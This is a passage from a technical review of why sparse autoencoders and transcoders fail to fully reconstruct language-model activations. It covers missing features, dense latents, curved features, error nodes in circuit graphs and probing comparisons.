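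Missing features can also contribute to the nonlinear error if features share dimensions. In the earlier example of two features stored in one dimension, any linear decoder loses at least half of each feature's variance. If an SAE has learned only one of them, at least half of the residual's variance counts as nonlinear error, even though the residual comes entirely from the missing feature.

Engels and colleagues tested their method on artificial activations, with mixed results. In one test, they used SAE reconstructions as the activations, since they knew which features these contained. They deleted dictionary entries to create missing features, then added Gaussian noise to the activations to imitate dense structure and to the new reconstructions to imitate introduced error. Their estimates correlated strongly with the amount of noise added, at 0.98 for dense structure and 0.90 for introduced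 error. But noise added independently to a reconstruction can't be predicted from the activation, so in this test they assumed the disputed claim that introduced error can't be predicted either.

The other test used sums of random vectors, with 100,000 features in 4,000 dimensions and about 100 active at once. No noise was added, so the estimate of nonlinear error should have been zero however many features Engels and colleagues deleted. Instead, it rose and then fell as they deleted more, probably because a linear map can't separate so many overlapping directions. They suggest that random vectors are a poor model of real features. That's plausible, but we don't know whether the real missing features are easier to separate.

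### Undiscovered features

Other evidence of missing features doesn't depend on the split. O'Neill and colleagues point out that the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude could list them all. But a network can name a borough without having a direction reserved for it, as with San Francisco's coffee shops. Shi and colleagues describe a more direct test by Leask and colleagues, who moved latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Adding all the latents that didn't resemble existing ones reduced the squared error by about 10%.

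O'Neill and colleagues suspected that SAEs miss features because a limited dictionary has to cover every subject. They trained SAEs on layer 20 of both Gemma 2 models using only medical text, 50 million tokens from about 195,000 questions and answers. These SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope SAEs of similar size and sparsity. Their latents included ones for infectious mononucleosis and taste sensations. Example Gemma Scope latents on medical text included ones for the word "often" and for the articles "a" and "an".

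They then repeated Engels and colleagues' regressions for Gemma 2 9B. The medical SAEs left a smaller residual, and linear maps could predict less of it. This is the best evidence that some linear error consists of features a dictionary could learn, because the linear error shrank when what the dictionary learned was changed.

A closer fit to common features could also have contributed. About 94% of the examples came from a single collection of medical entrance-exam questions, and O'Neill and colleagues put all the examples into a uniform format. The SAEs therefore had to reconstruct a much narrower range of activations than Gemma Scope does. Specialised training didn't reduce nonlinear error, which was higher than in Gemma Scope.

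SAEs may miss more features than the size of the residual suggests, because an SAE can reconstruct much of an activation by combining the wrong directions. Shi and colleagues report that, on artificial data, two types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance, yet only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any dictionary entry.

### Dense structure

The best evidence that activations contain dense structure comes from latents that SAEs have already learned. As mentioned earlier, *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* traced dense latents, which it defines as those active on more than 10% of tokens, to the network itself by removing their subspace and training a new SAE. As a control, the researchers instead removed the subspace of an equal number of ordinary latents from layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, and the new SAE still learned dense latents. The results were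 the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training didn't make dense latents disappear.

Dense latents tend to come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent can't be negative, so an SAE needs two of them to represent a quantity that varies in both directions along a line. The study identified several kinds:

| Kind of dense latent | Evidence for its function |
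|---|---|
| Position | The readout rises or falls with distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence |
| Context binding | Steering shifts the output toward a topic that the latent tracked earlier in the same text |
| Entropy | Removing the direction changes how spread out the next-token predictions are |
| Alphabet | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it promotes or suppresses most start with the same letter |
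| Meaningful words | Whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicts the latent's activity, with an AUROC of about 0.8 |
| Top principal component | One pair lies close to this component, but its function is usually unclear |

The most unusual latents are the context-binding ones, which seem to track whichever topic is current, so no fixed description fits them. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers steered the model along such pairs and had another language model classify which side of the pair each continuation matched. It labeled 2–5% of the continuations unclear when given examples from the same text, and 53–80% when given examples from other texts. The researchers couldn't rule out that these directions represent some abstract property that people find hard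 to name.

All these latents belong to the dictionary, so they show that dense structure exists but not that it makes up the residual. An SAE limited to about 50 active latents per token can't use many dense ones, because each takes one of those places on many tokens. The training objective may therefore favour leaving some dense structure out of the dictionary, which would put it in the residual.

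Engels and colleagues suggest adding a small channel without a sparsity limit to handle dense structure. Delisle and Tan's bypass is a one-dimensional channel of this type, and it helped little except in Qwen. If dense structure makes up much of the residual in the other models, it isn't caused by the top component. A channel with more dimensions would be a better test.

The study explains fewer than half of the dense latents it found, and some of the rest may be noisy mixtures of sparse features. Single latents can also be misleading even when the dense subspace is real. Delisle and Tan prove that infinitely many SAEs can reconstruct a single direction perfectly. For example, two dictionary entries can lie 80 degrees to either side of the direction, so that their perpendicular parts cancel when both are active. Removing both entries loses only the component along the direction, while removing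 just one leaves a squared error about eight times as large, almost all of it perpendicular to the direction. A large effect from removing one latent therefore doesn't show that the network uses that latent's direction.

### Curved features

A curved feature should leave mostly nonlinear error. For example, suppose an SAE represents points spread evenly around a circle using eight evenly spaced directions, only one of which can be active at a time. Projecting each point onto the nearest direction leaves 5% of the variance unexplained. The best linear map from the original points predicts only 5% of this residual, so the other 95% counts as nonlinear error.

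Such shapes do occur in language models. Shi and colleagues review work that found circular representations of days and months in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. They also describe an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B in which adding latents to SAEs kept improving their reconstruction of curved features long after the latents outnumbered the features' dimensions. This matches Michaud and colleagues' concern that curved features can take up many latents.

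But curved features don't easily explain why nonlinear error stays constant in middle layers as dictionaries grow. Increasing the number of directions around the circle from 8 to 16 would reduce the unexplained variance from 5% to 1.3%. If curved features caused most of the nonlinear error, that error should fall with larger dictionaries, unless the SAE uses the additional latents for something else. Curved features are a more plausible explanation in the layers where nonlinear error did fall.

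### Fitting error

If the residual came mainly from accidents of training, different methods should make different errors. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with Lorsa, a sparse replacement for attention layers. Lorsa consists of thousands of small attention heads that each write along one direction, with only a few active per token (64 of about 6,000 in Pythia-160M). An SAE reconstructs an attention layer's output from that output, while Lorsa predicts it from the layer's input.

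The two methods nevertheless had similar errors. In both Pythia-160M and Llama 3.1 8B, layers with a high FVU for one method tended to have a high FVU for the other. He and colleagues examined three layers of Pythia-160M more closely and found that the two methods also tended to have large errors on the same tokens. They report that the directions of the errors were also correlated.

The match in size isn't very informative, because a longer output vector will probably leave a longer error with any method. A match in direction is harder to explain as a coincidence and suggests a common cause. He and colleagues propose very rare features, dense or nonlinear components, or a general mismatch between sparse dictionaries and activations as possible causes. Their comparison can't distinguish between these, because both methods learn from the same kind of text and limit how many components can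 be active.

Engels and colleagues found a similar pattern among SAEs of different sizes. They could predict a larger SAE's squared error on each token well by multiplying a small SAE's squared error by the same constant for every token, so the larger SAEs mostly had high errors on the same tokens as the small one.

These patterns are evidence against random fitting error, but not against systematic errors caused by the sparsity limit. If a token has more features than the SAE can activate, the SAE has to leave some out or merge them, even if its dictionary has an entry for each. This would explain why nonlinear error falls when more latents can be active but changes little with a larger dictionary or a better encoder. Features missing from the dictionary better explain the part of linear error that shrinks with larger dictionaries or specialised training.

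Dense structure is harder to quantify. The rough estimate of 3% of variance for Gemma 2 9B would be too high if slightly wrong dictionary directions cause some of the linear error. It would be too low if linear maps miss some of the dense structure. In Engels and colleagues' first artificial test, the noise that imitated dense structure had a correlation of 0.14 with the estimate of introduced error, so some of what they call nonlinear error may be dense structure.

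## Does the unexplained part affect what the model does?

A residual's share of the variance is a poor guide to how much it affects the model's predictions. A residual with a quarter of an activation's variance might be noise that has no effect on later layers, or it might contain a fact that the next-word prediction depends on. To find out, researchers replace the activation with its SAE reconstruction, run the remaining layers as usual, and compare the model's predictions with the original ones. They measure the change as a rise in loss or as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different.

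### Size and effect can differ

Researchers often summarise a replacement test as "loss recovered", which compares the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from removing the activation altogether. Suppose a model's loss is 3.0 normally, 3.3 with the reconstruction, and 12 when the activation is set to zero. The score is then

(12 − 3.3)/(12 − 3.0) = 97%

If replacing the activation with its mean raises the loss only to 6, the same reconstruction scores 90% on that scale. Shi and colleagues warn against comparing scores across the two scales. A reconstruction can also score above 90% while seriously reducing the model's ability, because the score compares it with removing an entire layer's activation, which does far more harm.

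Some high-variance directions hardly affect the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe a case in which the direction with the most variance had no effect on the output after the first token. An ordinary SAE had 593 latents for it, while an "end-to-end" SAE, trained to preserve the model's predictions, had two. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) note in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that end-to-end SAEs generally have large reconstruction errors but change the predictions little.

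A component with little of the variance can also have a large effect on what the model does. In a 2026 study reviewed by Shi and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues separated out a small component of various concept vectors, made of directions that make the model more likely to produce particular words. This component typically held only 6–7% of a vector's variance. When the researchers swapped it for the matching component of another concept, that concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. When they swapped the remainder, which held over 90% of the variance, this happened in 5% of trials. The study used proprietary models, and nobody seems to have replicated it. It also didn't test whether SAEs reconstruct the influential component. But it shows why an FVU of 5% doesn't guarantee that the unexplained part has little effect.

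### Are SAE errors worse than random errors?

Any large enough error will change a model's predictions, so in 2024 Wes Gurnee tested whether SAE errors change them more than random errors of the same size. Using GPT-2 small and about 2 million tokens of text, Gurnee replaced each activation with either its SAE reconstruction or a random point equally far from the original activation. The reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much, measured by KL divergence, and Gurnee called their errors "pathological". The ratio was still above 2 when only one token's activation was replaced, so the effect doesn't come only from errors building up over the text.

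The random points were isotropic, while real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) didn't test SAE errors, but they compared different kinds of pushes in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*. They found that a real activation sits on a "plateau", where small pushes barely change the model's predictions. Isotropic pushes had much less effect than random pushes that matched the mean and covariance of real activations, and pushes toward another real activation had the most effect.

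Lee and Heimersheim then found a flaw in the last comparison. A push from one activation toward another adds the features of the second but also removes those of the first. For example, a push from the activation for a French text toward the activation for a contract adds features for legal language and removes features for French. Removing features that the model is using may explain much of the effect. They therefore used the difference between two activations other than the one being changed. With this baseline, real activations and random vectors with the same covariance had nearly the same effect. Heimersheim later added a note to the earlier post expressing less confidence in its result about directions.

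The new baseline also removed most of the effect Gurnee had found. In layer 6 of GPT-2 small, SAE errors changed the predictions about as much as covariance-matched random errors of the same length. The match was less close in other layers, and the forum version of Lee and Heimersheim's paper leaves open whether the baseline, the SAEs or the layers themselves cause this variation. Engels and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they say that the effect disappears.

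Whether an SAE error looks unusually harmful can depend on the baseline. Suppose activations have 100 dimensions and later layers read only 10 of them. For small errors, the KL divergence is roughly proportional to the squared length of the part of the error in those 10 dimensions. An isotropic error has 10% of its squared length there. If earlier layers write mostly in the dimensions that later layers read, the difference between two real activations might have 80% there. An SAE error with 40% there would then be four times as harmful as an isotropic error of the same length, but half as harmful as an equally long error in the direction of that difference.

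Comparison with the isotropic baseline shows that SAE errors lie in directions that matter more than average. Comparison with the realistic baseline shows that they mostly do no more damage than an ordinary difference between activations, scaled to the same length. But the model uses these ordinary differences to distinguish one text from another, so an error that is only as harmful as they are can still be very harmful. The replies therefore undermine the claim that SAE errors are unusually bad, but the errors can still matter.

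Even the realistic baseline doesn't match SAE errors exactly. SAEs reconstruct high-variance directions best, so their errors have a different covariance from the activations. A closer control would replace each token's SAE error with the error from another token, which would keep the typical size and directions of the errors but break their connection to the text. If this changed the predictions, the errors would have to contain information about the particular text.

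*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations out of latents, and made them more like real activations by copying statistical and geometric properties of the latents. The artificial activations still lacked the plateaus that surround real ones. They are therefore missing something that affects GPT-2's behaviour, though it could be the way latents combine rather than anything in the residual.

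### Error nodes in circuits

Errors matter most to researchers who want to trace how a model arrives at an answer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) do this with an attribution graph, a network diagram of the influences behind one prediction. Their cross-layer transcoder predicts the outputs of the model's feed-forward blocks from a small number of active latents. The graph's nodes are the input tokens, the active latents, the possible next tokens, and the transcoder's errors. Each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another. Error nodes have only outgoing edges, so the graph shows what an error affects but not what caused it.

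For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the errors back to the transcoder's predictions, which makes the output identical to the original model's. This would be true of any transcoder, even one that always predicted zero, because the error nodes would then supply the entire output of every feed-forward block. An exact match therefore doesn't measure how much of the computation the latents explain.

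Without the errors, the match is much worse. The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer model had 10 million latents and an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%. When it replaced the feed-forward blocks, the model's most likely next token stayed the same in only 50% of cases. This was a demanding test, because they chose tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Errors compound, since each layer receives inputs that earlier errors have changed. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the reconstruction error was higher, at 21.7%.

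Two scores measure how much a graph depends on its error nodes. To compute them, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale each node's incoming edges to add up to 1. The completeness score is the share of nodes' direct input that comes from tokens or latents rather than errors, weighted toward nodes with more influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the input tokens rather than at errors.

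Suppose the output gets 90% of its input from one latent and 10% from an error, and that latent gets 80% of its own input from the tokens and 20% from another error. The replacement score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The latent counts 0.9 times as much as the output, so the completeness score is

(1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8)/(1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.85

The replacement score falls with each extra step in a path, so a graph can explain most of each node's input but much less of the full path.

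The scores quoted earlier for the 18-layer model, 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, come from a single example prompt. Better reconstruction seems to raise both scores. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a transcoder for Qwen3-8B-Base that can distribute 360 active latents per token freely among the model's 36 layers. It reconstructed the feed-forward outputs more accurately than the other designs they compared, and its graphs scored higher on completeness and replacement.

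The transcoder's average FVU was 27%, but it varied greatly between layers. In a version with ten active latents in every layer, FVU was over 40% in layers 15 to 19, in the middle of the network, and under 4% in the last layer. Letting the transcoder move latents to the harder layers reduced the error there by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points, so the middle layers remained the hardest to explain.

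These scores don't measure what would happen if the errors were removed. Because the scores use absolute values, if one error node pushes a latent up and another pushes it down by the same amount, both count as influence, although removing both would leave the latent unchanged. The graphs also hold the model's attention patterns fixed, so they leave out any effect the errors have on which earlier tokens the model attends to. Errors could therefore matter less or more than the scores suggest.

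The share of error also varies between prompts. In one example, a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the latents related to refusal got their input. They suggest that the transcoder did badly because the prompt was so unlike ordinary text. This is a problem for safety research because the prompts that matter there are often unusual.

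Researchers have continued to use error nodes this way. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, includes transcoder errors in its graphs as sources alongside the input tokens.

### A task that depends on the errors

*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a write-up of preliminary results from an AI Safety Camp project, removed the errors from Gemma 2 2B, with an SAE at every layer, and measured how much worse the model became at choosing the right verb form. After a phrase such as "The girls that the assistants hate", for example, the verb has to agree with "girls". The researchers scored the model on faithfulness, which is how strongly it preferred the right verb form, scaled so that 1 meant the original model's preference and 0 meant its preference when every node was set to its average value.

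Faithfulness becomes unstable when the original model has almost no preference, because the calculation divides by a number close to zero. The researchers therefore kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts on which the model was confident. For a circuit of about 1,000 nodes, this lowered average faithfulness from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of the remaining prompts and failed almost completely on the rest, a split that the original average did not show.

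The researchers then replaced the SAE errors at the last token with their average values in all but the last two layers. Faithfulness fell to 0.13, so the model lost most of its ability to choose the right verb form. But restoring about 25 latents in layers 18 and 19 to their original values raised faithfulness to between 0.75 and 0.85, depending on the version of the experiment. The dictionaries therefore already had latents for most of what the model needed at that point, but they lacked something in earlier layers that the model used to compute those latents.

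One possible explanation is that the errors contained features the SAEs had missed. The researchers preferred another explanation, that the model built up a feature over several layers and the SAEs detected it only once it was complete. They acknowledged that their results don't settle the matter.

Fixing the errors may instead have produced activations unlike any the model normally computes, so that later layers stopped working properly even if the errors contained nothing about grammar. A different test makes this less likely to be the full explanation. When the researchers replaced an error with the one from a version of the prompt that called for the other verb form, the model's preference moved toward that form. This test is close to the control suggested above, since the new error was also a real SAE error. The result suggests that the errors contained information about whether the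 subject was singular or plural.

A reader of the post suggested separating linear from nonlinear error, but nobody in this project did. Engels and colleagues separated them for ordinary text and found that each part affected the loss roughly in proportion to its size. Repeating the grammar experiment with each part separately would show whether the missing information is in the linear part, where a larger dictionary might capture it. The experiment covers only one task in one model. Models also sometimes compensate for a removed component, which makes it look less important than it is.

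### Are concepts lost in the reconstruction?

If reconstruction discards information, a probe trained on what the SAE keeps should do worse than one trained on the original activations. Shi and colleagues summarise a large comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), who tested probes on SAE latents in four conditions where a good dictionary might be expected to help: few training examples, one class much rarer than the other, wrong labels, and test data of a different kind from the training data. On average, the SAE probes did worse than logistic regression on the raw activations in all four, although they did better on some datasets. Adding SAE probes to a set of other methods didn't consistently improve results either.

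This could happen because the SAE has lost the concept or because the concept is spread over many latents. For any probe with weights v, the readout of an activation splits into two parts:

v·x = v·x̂ + v·(x − x̂)

The first part comes from the reconstruction and the second from the residual. In the earlier example with activations (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), the SAE explained 90% of the variance but lost the second coordinate. A probe for the second property would be perfectly accurate on the activations but no better than chance on the reconstructions. No choice of latents could help, because the latents encode only the first coordinate.

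In the other case, the reconstruction still contains the concept, but no small group of latents does. Suppose an SAE has no latent for French in general but has 20 latents that each respond to a different, equally common kind of French text, such as recipes or contracts. A probe that can use only five of these latents will miss three-quarters of French texts. A probe on the reconstruction can detect all French texts if the 20 latents' directions share a component that other latents lack.

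We can therefore tell the two cases apart by training a third probe on the reconstruction. If this probe fails where a probe on the raw activations succeeds, the missing information is in the residual, at least in a form that a linear probe can read. If it succeeds where a probe on a few latents fails, the concept is spread across the latents. A linear probe on all the latents can reproduce any linear probe on the reconstruction, because the reconstruction is a linear function of the latents. It should do at least as well given enough training data, but may do worse with little data because it has tens of thousands of weights to learn.

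Dictionaries do split concepts in this way. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Latents also seemed to become more specific as the transcoder grew. A larger dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations better while making a concept harder to read from any one latent.

Board games allow a more exact test, because the researcher knows everything the activations might represent. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Karvonen and colleagues (2024) of a network trained on chess moves. Linear probes on its activations scored 0.98 at reading properties of the board. The best SAEs scored 0.48 when each property had to match a single latent, and 0.85 under a rule that predicted a property whenever any of a set of highly precise latents was active. The two SAE scores measure slightly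 different things, but the gap between them suggests that much of the information missing from single latents was present in groups of them. The rest might have been in the residual, or in combinations of latents that the rule couldn't detect.

Some SAE scores were probably low because the network itself represented the concepts poorly, rather than because the SAEs lost them. The study tested 15 strategic concepts of the kind that might help a player choose a move. Even the linear probes did relatively badly on six of them, and the SAEs did worst on the same six.

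Detecting a concept well with a single latent is also weak evidence that an SAE has learned the concept's direction. Shi and colleagues tested SAEs in which some parts were frozen at random values, or kept close to them, while the rest was trained. The best single latent in these SAEs detected concepts with a score of 0.69, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. The gap was wider when probes could use five latents. For detecting a known concept, a probe on the raw activations is the better default, since it leaves no residual and doesn't require choosing latents.
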